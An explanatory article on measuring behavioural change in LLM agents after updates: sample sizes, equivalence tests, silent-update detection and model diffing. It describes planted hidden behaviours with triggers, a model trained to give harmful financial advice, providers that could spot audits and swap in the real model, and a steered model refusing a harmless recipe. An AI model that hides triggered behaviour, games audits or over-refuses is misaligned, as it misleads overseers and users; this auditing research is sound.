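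Small differences between runs can grow because each step an agent takes depends on the text before it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of programming agents on 500 tasks. They ran each configuration ten times, and the share of tasks solved differed between the best and worst of the ten by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their text and then followed different strategies.

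Results on shorter tasks can vary much less between runs. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, asked three models to choose software tools and fill in their inputs. In ten reruns at temperature zero, only 0.7% to 2.7% of the 150 tasks switched between right and wrong. They also report that harmless rewording produced 11 to 58 times as much spread as rerunning, but that ratio appears to compare the spread of individual task scores with the spread of averages over 150 tasks. If both were measured the same way, rewording would produce roughly 1 to 5 times as much spread. A purchasing agent that negotiates over several emails is probably closer to the programming agents, but this would need to be measured.

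Where a provider still offers a temperature setting, lowering it makes scores steadier but less informative. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing so just to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose the decision on a claim depends on one word, and the agent waives the claim 60% of the time. At temperature zero, it would do so nearly every time. A fall from 60% to 52% would not show up in the score, but a further fall to 48% would look like a drop from nearly 100% to nearly 0%.

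### Comparing the old version with itself

Before testing an update, the operator should run the approved version through the suite twice and compare the results as if the second set came from a new model. Any difference is due to chance, since the model hasn't changed. If several such comparisons produce gaps of up to five percentage points in the waiver rate, a four-point gap after an update is weak evidence of change.

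This comparison should use the same scenarios and the same number of runs as the real test. *SPRING-5* (2026), a study of repairs to the documentation that agents read about their tools, first took a shortcut and estimated noise only from groups of tasks whose documentation happened to be unedited. For one model, none of these comparisons between identical texts crossed the threshold for an improvement, but in a direct measurement 9.2% did. The unedited groups were too few and too unusual to represent the rest.

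A judge model adds its own noise. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that a judge gave average relevancy scores of 0.49 and 0.41 in two evaluations with identical retrieved context. Having the judge score the same stored emails twice shows how much of the variation comes from scoring.

If an operator tests the old and new versions at different times, a temporary fault at the provider can look like a difference between them. This could have happened in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*. Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, over two weeks, and finished with one model before starting the next. An operator can avoid this problem by mixing tests of the old and new versions in random order.

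Xu and Wu also used a check for false alarms that needed no new runs. For each question, they pooled the 100 results from two models, randomly relabelled half of them "old" and half "new", and repeated the whole analysis. Across 1,000 such shuffles, they almost never found a change. With the real labels, they found that results had reliably changed on 12% to 24% of questions, depending on the test and the pair of models. Shuffling can't reveal noise that affects a whole batch of runs, such as a temporary problem at the provider, so the self-comparison is still needed.

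The team also found that a single run per version could not statistically confirm any of the 457 reliable changes identified across all the comparisons. When the team drew one answer per version, 396 pairs differed, but only 207 of those differences matched a reliable change in the same direction. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found a similar problem in smaller open models, where testing each question once missed 42% of the reliably changed questions and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged ones.

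### How many decisions a test needs

The number of runs depends on the size of the change the operator wants to detect and the risk of error it will accept. Suppose the old version cooperates 60% of the time, and the operator wants to detect a fall to 50%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. It also wants 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The standard formula, which Bhardwaj uses for comparing two versions, gives

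n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 420

independent decisions per version. The value 1.645 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate in one direction, and 1.282 to the 90% power. The middle bracket measures how much individual decisions vary, which is greatest for rates near 50%. The size of the change enters as a square, so detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many decisions.

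Bhardwaj's figure of about 100 trials per scenario is much lower because checking one version against a fixed pass rate of 90% is an easier problem. His printed formula, however, would give about 190 for his example. The table separates the two reasons for the difference, with the same error rates throughout.

| Fall to detect | Old rate known exactly | Both rates measured |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | About 100 decisions | 215 per version |
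| 60% to 50% | 210 decisions | 420 per version |
| 60% to 55% | About 830 decisions | 1,670 per version |

An operator can estimate the old rate closely by running the old version many times before the provider retires it. With 2,000 stored decisions from the old version, detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes about 240 decisions from the new version instead of 420. But the two sets come from different dates, so a change in the provider's servers could affect only one of them.

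A rate that covers only a rare situation takes more games to measure, because few of the decisions in each game count towards it. The forgiveness rate, for example, uses only decisions that follow a partner's defection. Detecting a rise from 4.5% to 9%, which could matter a lot in a long relationship, takes about 530 such decisions per version. Claude Opus 4.6 made only 179 in Affonso's games.

Fixed requirements pose a different problem because the acceptable rate of violations is zero. The approved purchasing agent misstated stock levels or rival quotes in 2 of 400 runs, a rate of 0.5%. A new version with the same rate would have a 13% chance of making no misstatements in 400 runs. Ruling out a rate of 0.5% or more with 95% confidence would take about 600 runs, all without a misstatement.

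### Rounds of one game are not independent

The 420 decisions must be independent, and ten rounds of one game are not. If the agent falls out with its partner in round 3, it will probably defect in several later rounds too. Statisticians describe this with an intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if decisions within a game are no more alike than decisions from different games, and 1 if every decision in a game is the same. With m decisions per game, the number needed grows by a factor of

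1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For ten rounds and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the operator needs 2,310 decisions, or 231 games, per version instead of the 42 it might have expected. Doubling the length of each game to 20 rounds, with the same correlation, would reduce the requirement only to 221 games.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the operator should estimate its own value from earlier games. Miller's analysis of DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, suggests that similar values do occur. The uncertainty in a model's score was three times as large after Miller allowed for questions that shared a passage, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 if the passages had equal numbers of questions.

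Running one work scenario, such as a late-delivery email, 420 times measures the agent's response to that email precisely but gives little information about how it handles late deliveries in general. In an example of Miller's, where question difficulty is spread evenly, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and further repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds in total. Once the operator has run each scenario a few times, writing new scenarios is usually a better use of its budget than more repeats. Bhardwaj adds that some providers reuse stored replies to identical requests, so repeats may not be new evidence.

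Running both versions on the same scenarios can reduce the number of runs needed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared models with smaller copies of themselves and found that matching results question by question cut the number needed to about a quarter. The reduction was large because the models and their copies gave the same result on most questions. Matching would not help with an agent that waives every kind of claim 60% of the time, because its decisions on the same claim would differ by chance in 48% of pairs. If the agent waived half the kinds of claim 90% of the time and the other half 30%, its decisions would differ in 30% of pairs, and matching would cut the number of runs needed by more than a third.

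### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of sameness

If the operator tests each version 20 times and finds no statistically significant fall in cooperation, that is almost no evidence that cooperation held steady. A test this small would miss a fall in the true rate from 60% to 50% about 84% of the time. If the operator approves an update whenever it finds no significant fall, testing less makes approval more likely.

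To show that behaviour has stayed acceptable, the operator has to start by assuming that the change exceeds the tolerance margin, and approve the update only if the results are strong enough to reject that assumption. A non-inferiority test does this in one direction, for example by showing that cooperation has not fallen by 10 points or more. If the cooperation rate is 60%, the test requires about 411 decisions per version to have a 5% risk of wrongly approving a fall of that size and a 90% chance of approving a version that hasn't changed.

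An equivalence test covers both directions. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), uses one test to rule out a fall of 10 points and another to rule out a rise of 10 points, and the update must pass both. This takes more decisions, about 520 per version, because an unchanged version can now fail in two ways, and each may happen only 5% of the time if the total is to stay at 10%.

Singh's published tables omit this last adjustment. They allow each of the two tests to fail an unchanged model 20% of the time and describe the result as 80% power. But an unchanged model would fail one test or the other 40% of the time, so an operator using the tables would approve it only 60% of the time.

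With 520 decisions per version, the 90% confidence interval extends about five points either side of the measured change. The update passes the equivalence test if the whole interval lies between −10 and +10 points.

| Measured change, in points | 90% interval | Has the rate changed? | Fall of 10 or more ruled out? | Rise of 10 or more ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −7 to +3 | Not shown | Yes | Yes |
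| −7 | −12 to −2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| +8 | +3 to +13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| −16 | −21 to −11 | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the update in the top row passes. The 7-point drop is inconclusive because the true change could be as small as 3 points or as large as 11. More runs might settle it. The 16-point drop is a regression beyond the margin.

An agent can forgive or cooperate too much or too little, so these behaviours need the equivalence test. The 8-point rise in the table would pass a non-inferiority test, even though the agent might be waiving far too many claims. Non-inferiority tests suit rules with a limit on one side only, such as the cap on price gaps between suppliers that differ only in name.

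A real change can still be small enough to accept. *NOLLI* (2026), a collection of puzzles in English and Korean, set an equivalence margin of 10 points for the difference between a model's scores in the two languages. Four models showed statistically detectable differences, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, and all four models passed the equivalence test.

Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a numerical equivalence margin in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculated the narrowest margins its results would satisfy after obtaining those results. It rightly treats these margins as limits on how large the effects could be, not as proof of equivalence.

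Tight margins require many test cases. The purchasing agent's specification allows its 80% waiver rate for first short deliveries to fall by five points or rise by ten. Showing that the rate stayed within that range takes about 1,100 independent cases per version, even if the true rate hasn't changed. If the true rate has fallen slightly, the number rises steeply, because the change is closer to the margin and harder to distinguish from it. An operator that can't run this many cases has to accept a wider margin or a greater risk of error.

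### Testing many measures at once

An operator that checks 20 independent measures, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. The chance is usually lower if the measures overlap, as reciprocation and forgiveness do when they are measured in the same games.

The Holm correction, which Bhardwaj uses, limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. Each of the 20 measures has a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing has changed. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/20. If it is below that limit, the tester compares the next with 0.05/19, and so on until a p-value is not below its limit. The measures tested before that one count as changed.

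The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient, keeping the expected share of false alarms among all alarms at 5%. It suits a search for behaviour that a person will then inspect, but Holm is better if any alarm blocks the release. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers both methods and applies them to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report. Corrections also make real changes harder to detect. At the strictest Holm limit for 20 measures, detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes about 820 decisions per version, instead of 420 without a correction.

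Equivalence tests have the opposite problem. If an update must pass on every measure, an unacceptable change in any one has at most a 5% chance of getting through, so the false-approval rate needs no correction. But a good update may fail by chance. The purchasing agent's specification sets margins for eight behaviours. If each test has a 90% chance of approving an unchanged version, and the tests are independent, that version will pass all eight only 43% of the time. Raising this to 90% would take about 820 decisions per version for each behaviour with a 60% rate and a 10-point margin.

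A failed equivalence test should lead to more runs or a closer look before any rollback. The operator can also reduce false alarms by basing the release decision on a few chosen measures and using the rest to flag what to investigate.

### Stopping early

Running 420 or 520 decisions per version can be costly. Bhardwaj puts the price of a complex agent run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so 520 runs of each version would cost $5,200 to $15,600. Stopping once the results look clear can save money, but *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) warns that repeating an ordinary test as results arrive, and stopping at the first alarm, raises the false-alarm rate. If an engineer runs a two-sided 5% test after each of ten equal batches, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%.

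The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, makes early stopping safe. After every decision, it updates the ratio between how likely the results would be if the rate had fallen to 50% and how likely they would be if it were still 60%. With the same error rates as before, a tester would proceed like this:

1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. If the agent cooperates, multiply the ratio by 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. If it defects, multiply by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25.
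3. If the ratio reaches 18 (0.90/0.05), stop and conclude that cooperation has fallen.
4. If the ratio drops to 0.105 (0.10/0.95), stop and conclude that it has not fallen to 50%.
5. Otherwise, run another decision and return to step 2.

If the agent cooperates twice and then defects, the ratio goes from 1 to 0.83, then 0.69, then 0.87, and the test continues. Thirteen defections in a row from the start would end the test with an alarm, and thirteen cooperative decisions would end it with a pass. On average, the test takes about 100 decisions if the cooperation rate is still 60%, and about 116 if it has fallen to 50%. A fixed-size test against a known 60% takes 210 decisions.

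Some tests will run much longer than the average, especially if the true rate is near 55%, so the operator needs to set a maximum length. A test that reaches it without an answer is inconclusive. The rule also requires independent decisions, so in ten-round games the tester could count only one decision per game, from a round chosen beforehand. Detecting a rise in cooperation requires a second ratio that compares 60% with 70%.

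This procedure treats the old rate as known. If the operator estimated the 60% from only 200 decisions, the true figure could easily be 54% or 66%, and the test could flag a new version whose behaviour hasn't changed.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses a related rule that can raise an alarm but can't pass the agent early. The auditor can stop at any time and for any reason, such as the budget running out unexpectedly. The auditor may declare a problem only if the ratio has reached 1 divided by the permitted false-alarm rate, which is 20 for a rate of 5%. Stopping without an alarm doesn't show that the agent is unchanged.

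### What AgentAssay adds

Bhardwaj combined many of these methods in AgentAssay, a free software package released in March 2026. It runs a scenario repeatedly and returns one of three verdicts. Suppose an agent must pass at least 85% of runs. If it passes 45 out of 50, the verdict is "inconclusive", because its true rate could be as low as 79%. If it passes 180 out of 200, the verdict is "pass". The verdict is "fail" if the top of the confidence interval is below 85%. When verdicts are inconclusive, a person reviews the release.

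AgentAssay's rule for comparing two versions is less reliable. It returns "fail" only if the measured drop is statistically significant and at least as large as the limit, δ. But when the true drop is exactly δ, chance makes the measured drop smaller than δ about half the time, so the rule would detect the regression in only about half of tests, not the 90% that Bhardwaj states. Comparing a confidence interval with δ avoids this problem.

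Bhardwaj tested the package with five models and three tasks (online shopping, customer support and programming) in 7,605 trials that cost $227. In the main comparison, the sequential test needed 22 trials instead of 100. However, every run in that comparison passed, so the likelihood ratio changed by the same factor each time and the test always stopped at the same point. With an agent that cooperates 60% of the time, the test would save about half the trials.

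Bhardwaj reports that "behavioural fingerprints" detected behavioural changes 86% of the time, while pass/fail testing detected none. A fingerprint describes one run with 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and what the run cost. A statistical test compares the average fingerprints of two sets of runs, taking all 14 numbers into account at once.

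This does not show that fingerprints detect 86% of regressions. The pass rate stayed at 100% throughout, so pass/fail testing had no drop to detect. Bhardwaj also had not introduced a known change, so there was no way to tell a correct alarm from a false one. Experiments with deliberate regressions were still in preparation when he published.

The idea is still useful for behaviour that a pass rate does not measure. But the 14 numbers capture little of how an agent treats others. A purchasing agent might waive a claim or contest it with the same tools, in the same number of steps and at the same cost. An operator could build a social fingerprint from the measures in its baseline profile, but would have to check the individual measures to learn whether an alarm reflected harm, improvement or a harmless change.

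A model update can't be tested on recorded runs alone, because recordings of the old model contain no decisions by the new one. Bhardwaj's claim that AgentAssay can cut the cost of testing by 100% by analysing recorded runs therefore doesn't hold for model updates. Bhardwaj acknowledges that regression checks need fresh runs of the new version and that stored runs can only replace those of the old one. Recordings can also show whether the old agent broke a rule, or how a different judge would have scored it.

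### Planting a known change

A test suite that finds no regression may be unable to detect one. The operator can check by adding a known fault to a copy of the approved agent, such as the instruction "After any late delivery, contest every claim from that supplier for the next three orders." If the suite doesn't detect the fault, it would probably miss an update with the same effect. The suite could miss it if all the scripted suppliers deliver on time, or if the tester looks only at average cooperation.

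Software engineers call this mutation testing and say that a suite "kills" a faulty copy when it detects the fault. In ordinary software, a different output is enough to detect a fault. An agent's outputs vary even without one, so Bhardwaj counts a fault as detected only if the verdict changes, the difference in pass rates is both significant and large enough, or the overall pattern of outputs shifts significantly. He proposes planting faults in the prompt, the tools, the model and the information the agent receives. For the purchasing agent, the planted faults should include excessive leniency and favouritism towards large suppliers as well as retaliation.

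Instructing an agent to behave differently produces a change of unknown size, which is often very obvious. To create a change of known size, the tester can have a program reverse a randomly chosen one in six of the agent's cooperative decisions. This lowers a cooperation rate of 60% to 50%. A suite designed to detect a drop of this size with 90% power should raise an alarm in about nine out of ten repetitions.

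The tester can use stored runs to estimate the statistical test's detection and false-alarm rates. The procedure is to draw random samples of games from the old version's records, reverse one in six cooperative decisions in some samples, leave the other samples unchanged, and apply the test to each. Repeating this a thousand times takes little computing time. Because each sample consists of whole games, the estimates take account of the correlation between rounds. The stored games don't show how partners would have reacted to the reversed decisions, so the tester still needs some live runs.

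The operator should also test the suite with changes that ought not to matter, such as replacing "supplier" with "vendor" in the instructions. If the suite flags a change in behaviour, either it is too sensitive or the agent depends on wording more than the operator realised. The operator can also swap in a model with a different record of cooperation. GPT-4o Mini cooperated far more often than GPT-5 Mini in Affonso's games, so a suite that can't distinguish agents built on these two is unlikely to detect a smaller shift.

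Passing these checks doesn't guarantee that the suite will detect a real regression. Mutation testing assumes that tests that detect simple faults will also detect complicated ones, and Bhardwaj notes that nobody has validated this for agents at scale. An instruction to retaliate changes one behaviour in an obvious way, while a model update can change many behaviours slightly, including some that no scenario covers.

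## Finding changes that were unannounced or unexpected

An operator with a good test suite can still miss a change. The provider may alter the served model without telling anyone, so nobody reruns the tests, or an update may change behaviour that none of the scenarios cover. Published documents won't always reveal an unannounced change because, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out, the model described in compliance documents may not be the one customers are using.

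### Comparing today's replies with stored ones

An operator can detect an unannounced change by storing the model's replies to a set of prompts when approving a version, then sending the same prompts again later. Even an unchanged model can reply differently to the same prompt, so the operator has to compare the overall pattern across many replies.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. It measures how often two replies to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word) in the same position. The tester averages this similarity over pairs of old replies, pairs of new replies, and pairs with one of each, then calculates

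distance = old–old similarity + new–new similarity − 2 × old–new similarity

If the model hasn't changed, the three similarities are about equal and the distance is close to zero. Suppose old replies match each other in 30% of positions, new replies match each other in 32%, and old replies match new ones in 22%. The distance is then 0.30 + 0.32 − (2 × 0.22) = 0.18. The tester then shuffles the labels "old" and "new" among the replies, as Xu and Wu did, to see whether chance could produce a distance this large.

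In the main trial, models continued 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for up to 50 tokens each. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a modified model about three times in four. The modifications were watermarks and compression, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. The test detected the lightest compression much less often.

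Gao and colleagues also swapped whole models, and the test detected every swap except some within Meta's Llama family. When Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 3 8B, the swap most like an ordinary version update, the test detected the change 76% of the time.

In summer 2024, the team checked 31 commercial services that ran Llama models. Eleven gave replies that differed from those produced by the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that Meta had published. With a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would account for only one or two of these. Each check cost less than a dollar. An operator that rents a closed model such as Claude has no published weights to test against, so it has to compare new replies with the service's earlier ones.

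*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the service. The tester runs an authentic copy of the model and generates, for example, 100 replies to the same prompt. The tester then scores every reply, including the service's, by how unlikely its tokens are under the authentic copy. If the service's reply scores higher than 37 of the 100, its rank is 0.37. If the service runs an identical model, its ranks over many prompts will be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a standard statistical test can detect an uneven spread.

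The rank-based test detected substitutions more reliably than Gao and colleagues' test with the same number of requests. It also works with ordinary-looking prompts, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to spot the test and answer with the real model. But the scores come from the model's own probabilities, so the tester needs the model's weights and can't use the test on a purchasing agent built on a closed model.

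### Prompts on which the model is undecided

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, made frequent checks much cheaper. They look for prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two first tokens, which they call border inputs. A language model gives every possible next token a score. If only two tokens are in contention and their scores differ by d, the probability of the leading one is

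p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where T is the temperature. Suppose an update breaks a tie by raising one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of that token rises only from 50% to 50.25%, which would take an enormous number of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%. A model that used to alternate between the two tokens now almost always picks the same one.

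The tester finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one first token. It stores 50 replies to each of five such prompts. A later check takes three replies per prompt, or 15 requests. If two first tokens are equally likely on a prompt, an unchanged model would give the same one all three times in a quarter of checks. This would happen on all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000, so the test uses the average across prompts.

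In trials on small open models, hourly checks of this kind scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect detection. They would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The next-best method that needs only the model's replies, a variant of Gao and colleagues' test, scored 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

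The test needs a temperature near zero and access to the first token the model writes. It failed on two services that hide the model's reasoning, and it can't run as designed on models that no longer offer a temperature setting, such as GPT-6 Astra. Even among the 131 mostly cheap services it searched, the team found no border inputs for 22%. These inputs are also specific to one model, so the operator may have to find new ones after every change.

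### What can set off an alarm

A fixed set of prompts avoids that search but takes more requests. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends 800 short prompts per check. The system converts each reply into a list of numbers representing its content, compares the new set with the baseline, and accumulates evidence over successive checks. In trials, it detected changes of model, version, compression and serving software at the next hourly check. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect.

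An alarm from this software doesn't prove that the model is new. In December 2025 it reported a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. A month earlier, nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 at another host, DeepInfra, had set off an alarm, while the service from Kimi's developer, Moonshot, stayed stable throughout.

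Other tests identify which of several known models is replying. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), one called LLMmap uses eight questions to distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. LLMmap is useful for checking whether a reseller supplies the model it advertises. But its designers wanted it to ignore minor changes, so it could identify the right model but miss a small update.

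### Did GPT-4o change in June 2026?

A result that no longer replicates can also raise suspicion of a silent update. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used a dated version of GPT-4o, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, to judge answers by another model, DeepSeek-chat. DeepSeek-chat had 11 ways of answering, such as working step by step or using analogies. When GPT-4o preferred one of its answers to a standard answer, a program made that way of answering more likely. Liu then measured how far habits learned on one set of tasks carried over to another, using a coefficient where 0 means no carry-over.

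In May, eight runs averaged 1.176, ranging from 0.74 to 1.74. In June, eight runs with the same settings all gave exactly 0. Liu concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. The difference is far too large to be chance, but that doesn't establish its cause.

Liu sent requests to OpenAI through a proxy service called api2d, which could have started returning errors or passing the requests to another model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a low-cost test for auditing such services.

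The exact zeros also look more like a fault than a change in GPT-4o's preferences. Liu's program picks ways of answering at random and adjusts their weights after every verdict, so a judge with new preferences should still produce slightly different numbers from run to run. But if no verdicts reached the program, the weights would never change and the coefficient would be exactly 0. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o, the weights were all equal and the accuracy was 0, and Liu excluded that result as a data artefact. Exact zeros also appeared in 29 of the 30 runs in which DeepSeek-chat judged its own answers, so the fault could be in Liu's program rather than at api2d.

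On June 27, Liu tested the same dated version through another service, DMXAPI, and the effect was back. Two sets of five runs averaged 1.254 and 1.007, with no zeros. A silent update could explain all the results only if OpenAI reversed it within weeks or the two services supplied different copies of the model. A temporary fault is a simpler explanation. Liu reasonably takes the new runs as confirmation that the May result was real, but they also weaken the case for an update. The paper lists a test through OpenAI's own API as completed in one place and as not attempted in another.

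The case is therefore good evidence that a measurement can fail to replicate within a month, but weak evidence that OpenAI changed the model. An operator who gets a result like this should check the raw replies and error messages, then repeat the test by a second route before concluding that the model changed.

### A cheap alarm followed by social tests

These methods detect changes in what a model writes but don't measure cooperation, so they may flag a change that has no effect on how the model treats suppliers. When Gao and colleagues trained a model further on computer code, their test detected the difference in how it continued Wikipedia articles. Such a test could also miss an update that changes how a model bargains but hardly affects how it continues an encyclopedia article.

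Running the social tests all the time would avoid both errors but cost too much. At Bhardwaj's prices, 520 runs a week would cost $135,200 to $405,600 a year. The operator can instead run them only when a cheap alarm goes off. A daily alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate would go off by mistake three or four times a year. If each false alarm triggered 520 runs, those runs would cost about $9,500 to $28,500 a year.

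For the purchasing agent, the two stages could work like this:

1. Every day, send the alarm prompts through the same account, region and settings that the agent uses, and compare the replies with the stored ones.
2. If the alarm goes off, repeat the check. Look for provider notices, errors and recent changes to the operator's own software.
3. If the difference persists, run a short social test, such as games with a partner that errs once and a sample of short-delivery claims.
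4. If the short test finds a change or is inconclusive, run the full suite.
5. If the full suite finds the behaviour acceptable, store the new replies as the alarm's baseline, but keep the original social baseline so that small changes can't add up unnoticed.

Chishti and colleagues group tests by risk, which suggests that the operator could begin the third step with the rules whose violation would do the most damage, such as honesty about stock.

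The old version may no longer be available when monitoring flags a possible change. The operator then can't run the two versions side by side and has to rely on the decisions it stored when it approved the old one. It should store whole conversations as well as totals, because it may later want to measure something it hadn't thought of.

Some faults affect only part of the traffic. Anthropic's 2025 routing error, for example, affected 16% of requests at its peak. A check of 15 requests at that point would have included two or three affected ones, probably too few to notice, while a check of 250 would have included about 40. An operator could therefore combine a small hourly check with a larger daily or weekly one.

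Gao and colleagues designed their test for any prompts the user cares about, so the operator could replace the Wikipedia fragments with supplier emails, which are closer to the agent's real work. The test could also compare decisions instead of wording, counting two replies as similar only if both waive the claim or both contest it. A change in greeting would then no longer set off the alarm, but detecting a moderate shift in the waiver rate would take hundreds of replies. An alarm based on wording needs fewer replies but will miss some social changes, so the operator should also run the social tests occasionally even when the alarm has not gone off.

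### Searching for differences without a list

Even the full suite tests only behaviour that someone thought to test. If the updated purchasing agent started asking small suppliers for a bank guarantee before placing an order, the tests might all pass, because no rule in its specification mentions guarantees.

Model diffing is a way to search for unannounced or unexpected changes without a list of what to look for. The name comes from the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a file have changed. GreaterWrong's *Model Diffing* credits Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, with popularising the term.

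The simplest methods need only the models' replies. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations. Another language model described the differences between each pair of replies. Software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". A judge model then checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. It recorded how often the behaviour appeared and, when it did, how often the hypothesis named the right model.

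The researchers compared this with a method in which another model reads both sets of replies and a tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks that model's internal activity into recognisable features. Features that occur more often in one set become hypotheses about how the sets differ. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the first gave broader descriptions. For example, it described organised tables where the second listed the punctuation marks that form them.

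Both methods found undocumented differences between the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview. A direct count confirmed that the share of replies with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Another hypothesis was that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice would give harmful advice. Every time the judge saw harmful advice, it came from that model. The behaviour appeared for only 3.4% of prompts, about 17 of the 500, so a smaller sample could easily have missed it.

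Neither method found the intended change in a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume the user is female. Both methods did detect real side effects of the training, which were shorter and poorer replies. The assumption about gender never appeared in the replies because few of the prompts were likely to elicit it. General chatbot prompts would be just as unlikely to reveal how a purchasing agent treats a supplier that delivers late.

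### Checking the proposed differences

A model used to find differences between two other models may report patterns that are due to chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by separating the search from the test. One model reads pairs of replies on a topic, typically 20, and proposes a difference. A second model scores replies to new prompts against that description, without being told which model wrote them. The proposed difference is accepted only if the scores separate the two models being compared after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

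The researchers planted 36 personas in copies of a Gemini model by adding an instruction. Their method recovered the persona in every run, even though the prompts were about other subjects. In a comparison of a model before and after researchers edited facts stored in it, an average of 41 out of 135 proposed differences passed a statistical test on one set of prompts. Without that test, a reader could not have told these 41 from the other 94. The differences that passed may still be unimportant, because the test shows only that they are real.

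In a 2026 research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team let an AI agent choose the prompts used to compare two models. This "diffing agent" had ten turns and could request up to five replies per prompt from each model. The team instructed it to assume the models were identical until it had strong evidence that they differed. They ran it 50 times for each pair of models, then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick the most interesting findings.

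Some of these findings would be hard to predict. When a prompt asked for an enthusiastic speech or diary entry, Gemini 3 Pro often added emojis, while Gemini 2.5 Pro used capital letters and exclamation marks. Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly named the heroes of its short stories Elias Thorne. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added crisis helplines when it refused requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. The team's spot checks supported the findings.

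The agent had a low false-positive rate when both models were the same, but five replies are a small sample when a model's choices vary. Suppose two identical models each waive half of all claims. The chance that one waives all five sampled claims and the other waives none is 1 in 512. Fifty investigations of ten turns each allow 500 comparisons, so about one would show this difference by chance. Five replies are also far too few to detect a moderate fall in a waiver rate.

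The team also planted odd behaviours with specific triggers, such as replying in French when the prompt is short. The agent was better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger. If it were testing the purchasing agent, it might detect that the new version writes sterner emails but not that this happens only after a supplier's third short delivery. It also missed the Gemma model's assumption about gender, which Kempf and colleagues' methods had missed too.

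### Comparing the models' internals

Differences that seldom appear in replies may be easier to find inside a model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), an Anthropic Fellows project, compares models by their features, the patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts. It uses a crosscoder, software that learns a common list of features for two models. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares a crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary. An ordinary crosscoder favours shared features, so it can miss concepts that only one model has. Jiralerspong and Bricken's version keeps three separate lists, one for shared features and one for each model's exclusive features.

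The researchers first compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B. They found a feature in Qwen that promotes the Chinese Communist Party's views and one in Llama that promotes American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, they unexpectedly found a feature in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B that makes it refuse requests for copyrighted text. To check that a feature affected behaviour, they strengthened or suppressed it while the model was writing. With the copyright feature at full strength, GPT-OSS-20B refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

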